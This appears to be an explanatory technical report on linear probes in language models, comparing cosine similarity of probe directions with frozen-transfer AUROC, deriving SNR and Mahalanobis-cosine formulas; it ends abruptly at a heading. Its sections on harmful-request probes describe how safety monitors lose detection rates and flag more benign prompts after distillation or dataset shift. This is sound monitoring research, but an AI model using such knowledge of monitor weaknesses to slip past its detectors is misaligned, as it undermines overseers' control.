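# Testing whether a concept direction is stable by moving a linear probe across layers, positions and datasets

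## Linear probes, concept directions and the transfer test

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal state, meaning the numbers the model computes while processing that text. Researchers train probes to find out whether the internal state carries information about, for example, the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review, and AI safety researchers train them to detect deception and harmful requests. A trained probe also defines a direction in the space of internal states, which researchers often call the model's "truth direction" or "sentiment direction". Calling it that implies some stability across layers, positions and datasets, so a direction that tracked truth only in layer 15, at the full stop, for sentences about cities would be too narrow for the name.

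There are two usual ways to check whether a concept direction is stable. One is to freeze the probe and apply it at another layer, at another position in the text, under another prompt or on another dataset. The other is to train a second probe in the new setting and measure the angle between the two probes' directions. The two methods often give different answers, and judging how informative each answer is requires knowing what a probe consists of.

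### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers that all work on the same set of vectors, one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector; both add to it:

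vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The vector after layer 20 equals the token's initial vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, writes out this sum over many layers.

Here, an activation is the value of this vector for one text at one layer and one position. Its length d is the same at every layer and position of a given model (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B), so a layer-20 probe can be applied to a layer-30 activation. The probe may also work there, because the layer-20 vector is still a term in the layer-30 sum, but the layers in between can add vectors that cancel or swamp the signal.

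A text has many tokens, so the researcher also has to choose a position. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied simple true and false statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and used the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. They had found that swapping activations there between a true and a false prompt changed the model's true-or-false answer. Other researchers average activations over several tokens. Either way, each text is represented by one vector x and has one label.

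### How a probe scores an activation

The probe has a weight vector w, as long as x, and a single number b, the offset. Its score is

w·x + b

that is, each coordinate of x times the matching weight, all added up, plus b. If the score is above zero the probe outputs "true", otherwise "false". The boundary between the two outputs is a flat surface perpendicular to w, and the score is the signed distance from that surface, multiplied by the length of w. Doubling both w and b changes no prediction, which is why the probe direction means w without regard to its length.

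The probe's score depends only on the component of the activation x along w. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that an activation can move any distance perpendicular to w without changing the score. In a 4,096-dimensional space, that leaves 4,095 dimensions in which movement has no effect on the probe.

Interest in concept directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weaker one that covers only some, and report substantial evidence against the strong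 version. An accurate probe bears only on the claim about projection. It shows that a label can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use that information, and the probe may depend on something correlated with the label, such as word frequency.

### Three ways to choose the weights

The simplest method, the difference-of-means probe, requires no optimisation. It sets w equal to the class-mean difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the positive and negative classes.

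Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, corrects δ for the way activations vary among examples with the same label. It sets w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance. This reduces the weight on directions along which same-label examples vary widely. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) restates the classical result that this direction maximises the distance between the class means relative to the within-class spread. In practice, Σ is hard to estimate and invert. In 8,192 dimensions it has about 33 million separate entries, and an estimate from a thousand statements has no inverse unless it is regularised.

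Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and searches for the w and b that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. A very heavy penalty moves the direction of w towards δ. If there is no penalty and a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, the direction converges to that of the separator with the widest margin. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the LDA direction when data is unlimited and the classes have equal covariance.

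Difference-of-means and LDA can give very different directions on the same dataset. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, the class means differ by 1 in both, and the within-class variance is 0.04 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The difference-of-means direction δ is (1, 1). LDA divides each entry by that coordinate's variance and gets (25, 1), which is about 43 degrees away. Both directions are valid, but LDA gives the better classifier for these data, while δ describes how the average activation changes with the label.

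Marks and Tegmark describe a related problem with logistic regression. If the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it, logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction, because cancelling the interference improves classification. They therefore apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only when they test a probe on the kind of data it was trained on, and use plain δ on other datasets. Unless two probes are fit by the same method with the same penalty, the angle between their directions will partly reflect the difference in method.

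### Cosine similarity in thousands of dimensions

The standard measure of that angle is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It weights all d dimensions equally.

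Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, unlike those in two or three dimensions. Let u and v be random vectors of length 1. If we rotate the coordinates so that u lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between u and v is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√d around zero. For the 384-dimensional embedding space in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), this is 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the full distribution of such angles.

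At d = 4,096, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between two probes is about 19 times larger than that, even though the directions are still 73 degrees apart. So a cosine of 0.3 can be strong evidence that two directions have something in common without being good evidence that they are the same direction.

However, this baseline assumes that directions spread evenly over all d dimensions, and activations do not. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its data occupy fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two random directions inside a 100-dimensional subspace typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.1, so 0.3 looks much less impressive. A safer baseline comes from the data themselves. Tsatsos measured how far a "safety direction" rotates when developers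 train a base model further, and built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Under one of the two kinds of further training, distillation (in which the model learns from a stronger model's outputs), the control directions rotated by amounts comparable to the safety direction's.

### The frozen transfer test

The other approach moves the probe from one place, the source, to another, the target, without using angles. Source and target may differ in layer, token position, prompt or dataset. Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from base models to their successors, but the protocol is the same and he describes it unusually clearly.

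1. Train the probe on labelled source activations, and keep some examples back to measure how well it does at home.
2. Freeze everything: w, b and any preprocessing.
3. Score the target activations with the frozen probe. When source and target are two layers or positions of the same texts, use only texts that were absent from the training set.
4. Train a second probe on the target itself, and test it on target examples it has not met. This is the target's own probe.
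5. Compare the frozen probe's result with that of the target's own probe and with chance.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Many researchers standardise activations before fitting, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and standard deviations are part of the probe because they help determine the weights and offset it effectively applies to the raw activation. Recomputing them on the target partly refits the probe, even if w is unchanged. Tsatsos reuses the base model's values.

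The target's own probe helps distinguish two possible causes of a poor transfer result. The direction may have changed, or the target may hardly contain the information in linear form, in which case no linear probe would do well. Tsatsos calls the target's own probe the ceiling, which is roughly accurate, though a frozen probe from a larger source can beat it when there are few target examples. Testing the target's own probe on held-out examples is essential because a linear classifier can generally fit even random labels when the space has many more dimensions than there are examples. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, for instance, has 354 statements in a space of several thousand dimensions.

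Chance can also be the wrong baseline if a simpler explanation predicts a better or worse result. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict how much the model Gemma-3-27B favours various tasks in its default role as an assistant, then applied it unchanged under a prompt that cast the model as evil. The evil persona's preferences correlate with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that predicts only the assistant's preferences should score about −0.15. The probe scored +0.24, which is modest but well above that baseline.

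### Accuracy and AUROC

Transfer accuracy is the share of target examples that the frozen probe classifies correctly with its original threshold, so it depends on both w and b. Suppose false statements score around −1 on the source and true ones around +1. If every target activation is shifted by the same amount, the scores might become 2 and 4, and the probe would label everything true. Its accuracy on a balanced dataset would fall to 50 per cent, although w would separate the classes as cleanly as before.

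A uniform shift in the scores does not change AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), because AUROC depends only on their order. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The example above therefore keeps an AUROC of 1. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and values well below 0.5 indicate a reversal, in which the probe still separates the classes but with the labels swapped.

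Accuracy and AUROC also have different baselines when the classes are unequal in size. Of the 2,474 prompts in Tsatsos's independent test set, 1,819 count as safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have an accuracy of 74 per cent and an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is usually more informative about whether a direction is stable, because it does not depend on the probe's offset, which is not part of the direction. Someone deploying the frozen probe as a detector also needs to know its accuracy, or needs a few labelled target examples to reset the threshold.

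### Two criteria of stability

"The direction is stable" can mean that the source probe and the target's own probe point in nearly the same direction, or that the frozen source probe still works on the target. If the cosine between the two probes is exactly 1, they rank all examples in the same order, so they have the same AUROC on the target. If the cosine is lower, the two criteria can disagree. Transfer may also succeed from A to B and fail from B to A, whereas the cosine is symmetric.

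Whether the probe's performance or the direction's angle matters more depends on the purpose. A monitoring team that wants to avoid retraining its detector needs the frozen probe to keep working, even if the direction has rotated. Tsatsos found rotations of 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, while the transferred probe's AUROC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A researcher who claims that a model has a single truth direction is making a claim about geometry, so the probe's continued accuracy is not enough to support it.

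The gap between transfer and cosine similarity is much larger for the truth probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Ying and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes to layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaging activations over the tokens of the model's response. A probe trained on statements that are true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides") reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level") without retraining, although its cosine similarity with the probe trained on empirical statements was near zero. The cosine was also near zero for most other pairs, including some that transferred badly. For example, a probe for sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, had an AUROC of only 0.60 on the definitional statements.

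## Why transfer accuracy and cosine similarity can disagree

The nearly orthogonal truth probes could transfer so well because cosine similarity compares two weight vectors and ignores the data, while AUROC depends on how the target activations are spread along a single weight vector. A short derivation from signal detection theory makes this precise.

### From scores to AUROC

Take a frozen probe with weights w and offset b, and draw one positive and one negative example at random from the target. AUROC is the probability that the positive example gets the higher score, so what matters is whether the difference

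(w·x₁ + b) − (w·x₀ + b) = w·x₁ − w·x₀

is above zero. The offset cancels.

The average of this difference is w·μ₁ − w·μ₀, which equals w·δ. Its variance is the sum of the score variances in the two classes, because the draws are independent. Within a class, the scores have variance wᵀΣw: for every pair of coordinates, multiply the two weights by the covariance of the coordinates, then add everything up. If Σ is the average of the two classes' covariances, the difference has variance 2wᵀΣw. If the scores in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, then so does the difference, and the probability that it is positive is

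AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), with SNR = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below z. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the distance between the class means divided by the within-class spread, both measured along w.

An SNR of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, and SNRs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 0.76, 0.92, 0.983 and 0.998. The curve flattens quickly, so a drop in SNR from 4 to 3 lowers AUROC by only 0.015, while a drop from 2 to 1 lowers it by 0.16. A negative SNR gives an AUROC below 0.5, which means the probe tends to rank the two classes in the wrong order.

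In their paper on comparing linear probes, Ying and colleagues state this result for balanced classes with Gaussian projections. (Balance matters when Σ comes from pooled data; AUROC itself does not depend on class sizes.) Only the scores need to be Gaussian, not the whole activation vector. This is much easier to satisfy because a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates is often close to Gaussian. On real activations, they found that the scores within each class were largely normal and that the measured AUROCs mostly lay on the predicted curve, which has no fitted parameters.

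The source data affect the formula only through w, while δ and Σ come from the target. The direction of the target's own probe is not in the formula and serves only as a benchmark. The highest SNR that any direction can reach is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and the LDA direction Σ⁻¹δ reaches it. A frozen probe can fall far short of that maximum and still rank almost every pair correctly. Ying and colleagues report a maximum above 20 for every task they studied, and a probe with one fifth of 20 has an SNR of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. Their figures are probably too high, because estimates of this maximum from limited data in thousands of dimensions tend to be inflated, but even if the maximum were 10, a probe would need only two fifths of it to reach the same AUROC.

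### Three cases in two dimensions

Suppose the target's class means differ by δ = (4, 0) and, within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the first has a variance of 1. The target's own probe is then (1, 0), with an SNR of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998, whatever the variance of the second coordinate.

Suppose the second coordinate barely varies, with Σ = diag(1, 0.0001), and the source probe is (0.30, 0.954). Its cosine similarity with the target's own probe is 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees. Along the source probe, the class means are 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 apart and the within-class standard deviation is √(0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.0001), or about 0.30. The SNR is therefore 4.0, and the AUROC is still 0.998 because most of the probe's weight is on a nearly constant coordinate and hardly affects the ranking.

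If the second coordinate varies a great deal, with Σ = diag(1, 400), a source probe of (0.95, 0.312) looks much better, with a cosine of 0.95. The class means are 3.8 apart along the probe, but the within-class spread is √(0.9025 + 0.0973 × 400), or about 6.3. The SNR drops to 0.60 and the AUROC to 0.665. An error of only 18 degrees lowers the AUROC this much because it tilts the probe towards the noisiest direction in the data.

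In the last case the source probe is exactly (1, 0), but both target classes sit 10 units further along it than they did in the source. The cosine is 1, and the AUROC is still 0.998 because δ and Σ have not changed. With balanced classes and a threshold midway between the source's class means, however, accuracy falls from 97.7 per cent on the source to 50 per cent on the target. If the midpoint between the classes moves by c within-class standard deviations, the accuracy is

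½ [Φ(SNR/2 + c) + Φ(SNR/2 − c)]

A shift of only 2 reduces accuracy to 75 per cent. Such shifts can easily arise when a new prompt or a later layer adds nearly the same vector to every activation. If the target is balanced, subtracting its mean activation and using the midpoint as the threshold corrects for the shift without labels.

Redundant coordinates, like nearly constant ones, can let a probe with a low cosine succeed. Suppose both coordinates carry the label, with δ = (4, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01). The target's own probe is then proportional to (4, 100), so it relies mostly on the second coordinate, which has much lower variance. A source probe of (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate and has a cosine of 0.04 with the target's probe, but its AUROC is 0.998 because either coordinate is enough to separate the classes.

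Cosine similarity also depends on the units of the coordinates, while AUROC does not. In the example with the nearly constant coordinate, multiplying that coordinate by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves every score unchanged, but the source probe becomes (0.30, 0.0095) and its cosine with the target's own probe rises from 0.30 to above 0.999. Tsatsos found that, with unscaled activations, the cosine between the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. This happened because a few residual-stream coordinates have very large values and dominate the cosine. He therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before measuring angles. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the data removes the dependence on units.

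### When the angle does decide transfer

If w has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the target's class-mean difference, then w·δ = ‖δ‖ cos θ and

SNR = ‖δ‖ cos θ / σ

where σ is the within-class spread along w. If the spread is the same in every direction, σ is a constant and δ is itself the best direction. The frozen probe then keeps exactly the share cos θ of the best available SNR.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a version of this result for classification error. In their example, a difference-of-means probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, and then has to classify blue ones. Their Proposition 1 puts the error on blue shapes at about

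Φ(−‖δ‖α / 2σ)

where δ and σ are the blue shapes' class-mean difference and within-class spread along the probe, and α is the cosine between the red and blue class-mean differences. A larger α always means fewer errors, provided that ‖δ‖ and σ stay fixed and that the blue activations are centred on the midpoint of their two class means. Fixing σ excludes the examples with very quiet and very noisy coordinates, and the centring excludes the shifted threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that the error also changes if δ or σ does. When they trained a deep network on synthetic data, the formula closely matched the measured error.

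Even under these conditions, a frozen probe with a low cosine can transfer well. The cosine determines what fraction of the target probe's SNR the frozen probe keeps, so transfer accuracy also depends on how high that SNR was. If the target's own probe has an SNR of 20, a frozen probe with a cosine of 0.2 has an SNR of 4, which is still enough for nearly perfect accuracy.

Their model also explains how a direction can rotate between contexts. Write the mean activation for shape s and colour c, each coded as +1 or −1, as

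μ(s, c) = m + s·a + c·k + sc·i

with a for the effect of shape, k for the effect of colour and i for their interaction. The shape direction is 2(a + i) for red objects and 2(a − i) for blue ones. When a and i are perpendicular, the cosine between the two shape directions is

(‖a‖² − ‖i‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖i‖²)

If the interaction is half as long as the shape effect, the cosine is 0.6. If the two are equally long, the cosine is 0, and if the interaction is longer, the probe reverses. The colour effect k does not affect the cosine, but it moves both blue classes together, which shifts their scores relative to the threshold unless k is perpendicular to the probe.

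### Cross-condition generalization

Neuroscientists had already developed a similar pair of measurements for brain recordings. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that responded to each of four images by holding or releasing a button. The correct responses switched without warning between two contexts, giving eight conditions. A linear decoder trained on trials from all eight could tell the contexts apart, but it could have done so by learning each condition separately.

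They therefore measured cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). They trained the decoder on some conditions from each context, tested it on the held-out conditions, and averaged its accuracy over the ways of splitting the conditions. This is a frozen transfer test with different conditions as source and target. In some cases CCGP was far lower than ordinary decoding accuracy. Just after the image appeared, ordinary decoding of context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was about 90 per cent accurate, while CCGP was at chance.

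Bernardi and colleagues also defined a parallelism score, which plays the role of cosine similarity. They paired conditions across a distinction, drew a vector in each pair from the mean activity on one side to the mean on the other, and averaged the cosines between these vectors for the best pairing. High parallelism usually went with high CCGP, but they list several reasons why one does not guarantee the other. The score does not account for the shape of the noise, which can make transfer fail as in the noisy-coordinate example. The test conditions may be closer together than the training conditions, which makes δ smaller. The four condition means may also form a slanted parallelogram rather than a rectangle. The directions are then perfectly parallel, but the test pair is displaced along the probe and falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Because CCGP is an accuracy, this displacement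 lowers it even where AUROC would be unaffected.

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) notes that a decoder trained on one set of activity patterns can fail on a linear transformation of that set, because the transformation may not preserve the decoder's axis. It separates chance-level CCGP from CCGP significantly below chance, which it calls inverted axis generalization and this report calls a reversal. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies CCGP and the parallelism score to language models, training on three of the four conditions on each side and testing on the fourth.

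### The four combinations

The table assumes that transfer means AUROC compared with that of the target's own probe, except where it mentions accuracy.

| Cosine with the target's own probe | Transfer | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probes share a direction, and the target has no large variance where they differ |
| High | Low | The small difference between the probes lies along a very noisy direction; or, for accuracy only, the scores have shifted past the threshold |
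| Low | High | The probes differ mainly where the target hardly varies; or several directions carry the label; or the target's classes are so far apart that a small share of the separation is enough |
| Low | Low | The label lies along a different direction in the target |

If the target's own probe also does badly, the comparison means little. The probe's direction is then mostly sampling noise, so we should expect a low cosine even if the concept's direction has not moved.

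Transfer accuracy and cosine similarity sometimes agree, as they did for Gilg and colleagues' preference probes on Gemma-3-27B. The probes from layer 26 onwards had similar directions, and each predicted preferences well at the others' layers. Between early and late layers, the cosines were near zero and the probes transferred poorly.

The most extensive evidence that a high cosine can occur with poor transfer comes from steering rather than probing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations, derived from different prompt templates. With the base version of Llama, 4,616 pairs of templates had vectors with a cosine above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 0.40. The task a pair belonged to explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage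 points more. The SNR formula does not cover these results, because a steering vector's success depends on what later layers do with it, but they show that a high cosine does not guarantee good transfer in steering either.

The plain cosine between probes is an unreliable guide to transfer. In a comparison by Ying and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 72 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC among gender-classification datasets but only 6 per cent among eight general language datasets. In the earlier work on truthfulness, they attribute the cosine's unreliability to the thousands of dimensions in which activations barely vary. Differences between probes in those dimensions lower the cosine without affecting classification, as in the example with the nearly constant coordinate.

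### Harmful-request probes in successor models

Tsatsos used the equal-spread case to predict how much separation a probe should lose when a successor replaces the original model. He used two successors for each of four base models: the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model.

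His training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both classes contain alarming words by design (one safe request is "How can I kill a Python process?"). He averaged each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens, fitted a logistic regression to the base model's averages, and tested it on types of prompt absent from its training data. The rotation is the angle between the base model's class-mean difference and the successor's at the same layer.

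If the classes were equally spread in every direction and the rotation were the only change, the frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the successor's class separation. Tsatsos measured the actual fraction by converting each AUROC to an SNR, using SNR = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and dividing the frozen probe's SNR by that of the successor's own probe.

| Base model | Base AUROC | Distilled: rotation | Predicted share | Share kept | AUROC change | Instruction-tuned: rotation | AUROC change |
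|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

All four distilled models kept more separation than the angle predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it does not affect the probe's score. The evidence for this is weak. The interval around the difference excludes zero only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap. The instruction-tuned models kept a larger share than predicted in two cases and a smaller share in two. The SNR formula allows both outcomes, depending on Σ, so these results are compatible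 with it but are not a strict test of it. A stricter test would calculate the expected AUROC from each successor's own δ and Σ.

The AUROC changes also understate how much the rotation hurt the frozen probe's performance. They compare the probe's score on the successor with its score on the base model, but the successors' classes were easier to separate. A probe trained on the successor beat the base model's score in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052. The frozen probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 below these newly trained probes. In several cases, the loss from the rotation roughly offset the gain from easier separation, so the frozen probe's AUROC stayed about the same.

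The size of the rotation was not clearly related to the change in AUROC. The largest change, a gain of 0.027, came with one of the smallest rotations. The cosine between the base probe's weights and those of the distilled model's own probe was lower still, between 0.67 and 0.77 in unscaled coordinates. Tsatsos treats these values as lower bounds on agreement, because he did not measure how much two probes for the same model would differ.

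His 38 control directions suggest that the rotation is not specific to harmfulness. For 35 of them, he divided the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three separated prompts by whether they began with "How", by whether they contained a capitalised word after the first, and by whether they were longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-split directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth, with cosines differing by about 0.01. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

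Tsatsos then tested the probes on another benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and benign requests that sound harmful. AUROC on the base models was lower here, at 0.67 to 0.84, but moving to a successor again changed it little, by −0.015 to +0.053. But a threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's toxic ones. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged more benign prompts after moving between models, with rates of 29 to 42 per cent on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. Since AUROC had hardly changed, the scores of benign and toxic prompts probably rose together, as in the example where both classes move along the probe's direction.

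A probe could also transfer because it responds to wording, which is identical for both models. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the base-model probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, so some of what transferred there was probably sensitivity to alarming language.

### Truth and refusal directions after post-training

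Truth probes also transfer well from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed difference-of-means probes on the base Llama-3.1-8B, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the instruction-tuned version. The three truth directions had high cosine similarity. For the transfer test, they trained each probe on five sets of true and false statements and tested it on a sixth, so transferring a frozen probe changed both the model and the dataset. On the instruction-tuned model, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points below and 3.8 points above the instruction-tuned model's own probe. With Mistral-7B, the range was 0.2 points below to 4.7 above.

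Transfer accuracy can depend heavily on the target model. The base model's probe classified 81 per cent of the statements about cities correctly from the base model's activations and 96 per cent from the instruction-tuned model's. The probe's weights were the same in both tests, so the improvement must come from how the instruction-tuned model represents the statements.

For refusal, however, Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained models. They computed each direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, and tested transfer by steering. Adding the instruction-tuned model's own direction made it refuse all of the harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent. But in the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, adding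 the base direction produced refusals 85 per cent of the time, despite the low cosine similarity.

This seems to conflict with Tsatsos's results. He also subtracted the mean for safe prompts from the mean for unsafe ones, but found that the direction rotated only 17 to 34 degrees after instruction tuning. Differences in procedure could explain much of the gap. Tsatsos compared directions at the same layer, on identical raw text, and used safe prompts that share their vocabulary with the unsafe ones. Du and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with ordinary ones, and searched all layers and token positions for the direction that steered best. They therefore selected directions for their effect on refusal, which post-training deliberately changes, whereas a probe for harmful requests only has to separate two kinds of prompt.

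## A cosine similarity weighted by the variance of the data

The plain cosine is unreliable because a coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as one that decides every prediction. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the target data vary along it. For a source probe u and the target's own probe v, it is

cos_C(u, v) = uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu · vᵀCv)

where C is the total covariance of the target activations, taken over all examples regardless of their labels. If the data vary equally in every direction, this reduces to the plain cosine.

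The term uᵀCv is the covariance between the two probes' scores across the target examples, and uᵀCu and vᵀCv are the variances of those scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation coefficient between the two probes' scores. Two nearly perpendicular weight vectors can have a Mahalanobis cosine close to 1 if their scores rise and fall together on the target. Like transfer, the measure can change when source and target are swapped, because C then comes from the other dataset.

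### Why the covariance is not inverted

The name comes from Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse of the covariance. The distance between two data points x and y is √((x − y)ᵀC⁻¹(x − y)), so a gap counts for less in a direction where the data vary widely. Ying and colleagues explain in a footnote that the cosine needs the opposite weighting because it compares probe weights, which transform inversely to data points. In the earlier example, multiplying a coordinate by 100 meant dividing its weight by 100.

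Whitening replaces each activation x with C^(−1/2)x, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. This gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction and removes correlations between coordinates. To preserve the probe's scores, each weight vector w must become C^(1/2)w. The plain cosine between two transformed weight vectors equals the Mahalanobis cosine between the original ones. Weighting by C⁻¹ would instead amplify directions in which the data barely varies, where differences between probes are mostly noise.

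### The closed form

Ying and colleagues prove that the Mahalanobis cosine depends on only two numbers when the target classes are balanced and the target's own probe is the LDA direction v = Σ⁻¹δ. These are the frozen probe's SNR on the target, s, and the Fisher distance, z_max = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which is the highest SNR any direction can reach.

The proof splits the total covariance into variation within the classes and variation between them. With balanced classes, the class means lie at +δ/2 and −δ/2 from the overall mean, so

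C = Σ + ¼δδᵀ

The length of u does not matter, so we can scale it until its within-class score variance is 1, which makes u·δ equal to s. We also have Σv = δ and v·δ = z_max². The three terms of the cosine are then

uᵀCv = s + ¼ s z_max² = s (1 + z_max²/4)

uᵀCu = 1 + s²/4

vᵀCv = z_max² + ¼ z_max⁴ = z_max² (1 + z_max²/4)

and dividing the first by the square root of the product of the other two gives

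cos_C(u, v) = (s / z_max) √( (1 + z_max²/4) / (1 + s²/4) )

The expression is 1 when s = z_max, 0 when s = 0 and −1 when s = −z_max. As z_max grows, it approaches s/√(4 + s²). Only the formula for AUROC requires Gaussian scores.

The measure behaves as intended in the two-dimensional examples from the previous section.

| Source probe | Plain cosine | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
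| Most weight on a nearly constant coordinate | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| Tilted 18 degrees towards a very noisy coordinate | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.665 |
| Uses only one of two coordinates that carry the label | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| Right direction, but both classes have moved along it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.998 |

In the first example, C is diag(5, 0.0001), so the large weight on the second coordinate contributes almost nothing. In the second, C is diag(5, 400), and the small weight on the noisy coordinate accounts for about 90 per cent of the variance in the frozen probe's scores. A covariance does not depend on the mean, so the Mahalanobis cosine cannot detect a shifted threshold, as in the last row, where accuracy is 50 per cent.

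### Two S-shaped curves that make a near-straight line

For a given target, AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine are both functions of s. Both rise steeply around s = 0 and level off towards the ends, so plotting one against the other gives a curve close to a straight line. The table uses the large-z_max limit and compares AUROC with a straight line through the centre.

| SNR s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
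|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.998 | 1.005 |
| 6 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 1.035 |

The slope of that line is the ratio of the two derivatives at s = 0. AUROC rises by 1/(2√π) per unit of s and the cosine by 1/2, so the slope is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The cancellation is imperfect, so the slope rises to 0.629 at s = √2 and then falls to about 0.35 at s = 3 and 0.12 at s = 4. Ying and colleagues found fitted slopes close to 0.564 in real data, mostly a little below it, which makes sense if some of the probe pairs lie on the flat part of the curve.

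They call this slope universal because it hardly depends on the task once z_max is above about 20. But it could not have been very different, because when z_max is large, the cosine runs from −1 to 1 while AUROC runs from 0 to 1, and a straight line joining the two ends has a slope of 0.5 whatever the task. It is more surprising that the curve bends so little between the ends.

### How well it fits real probes

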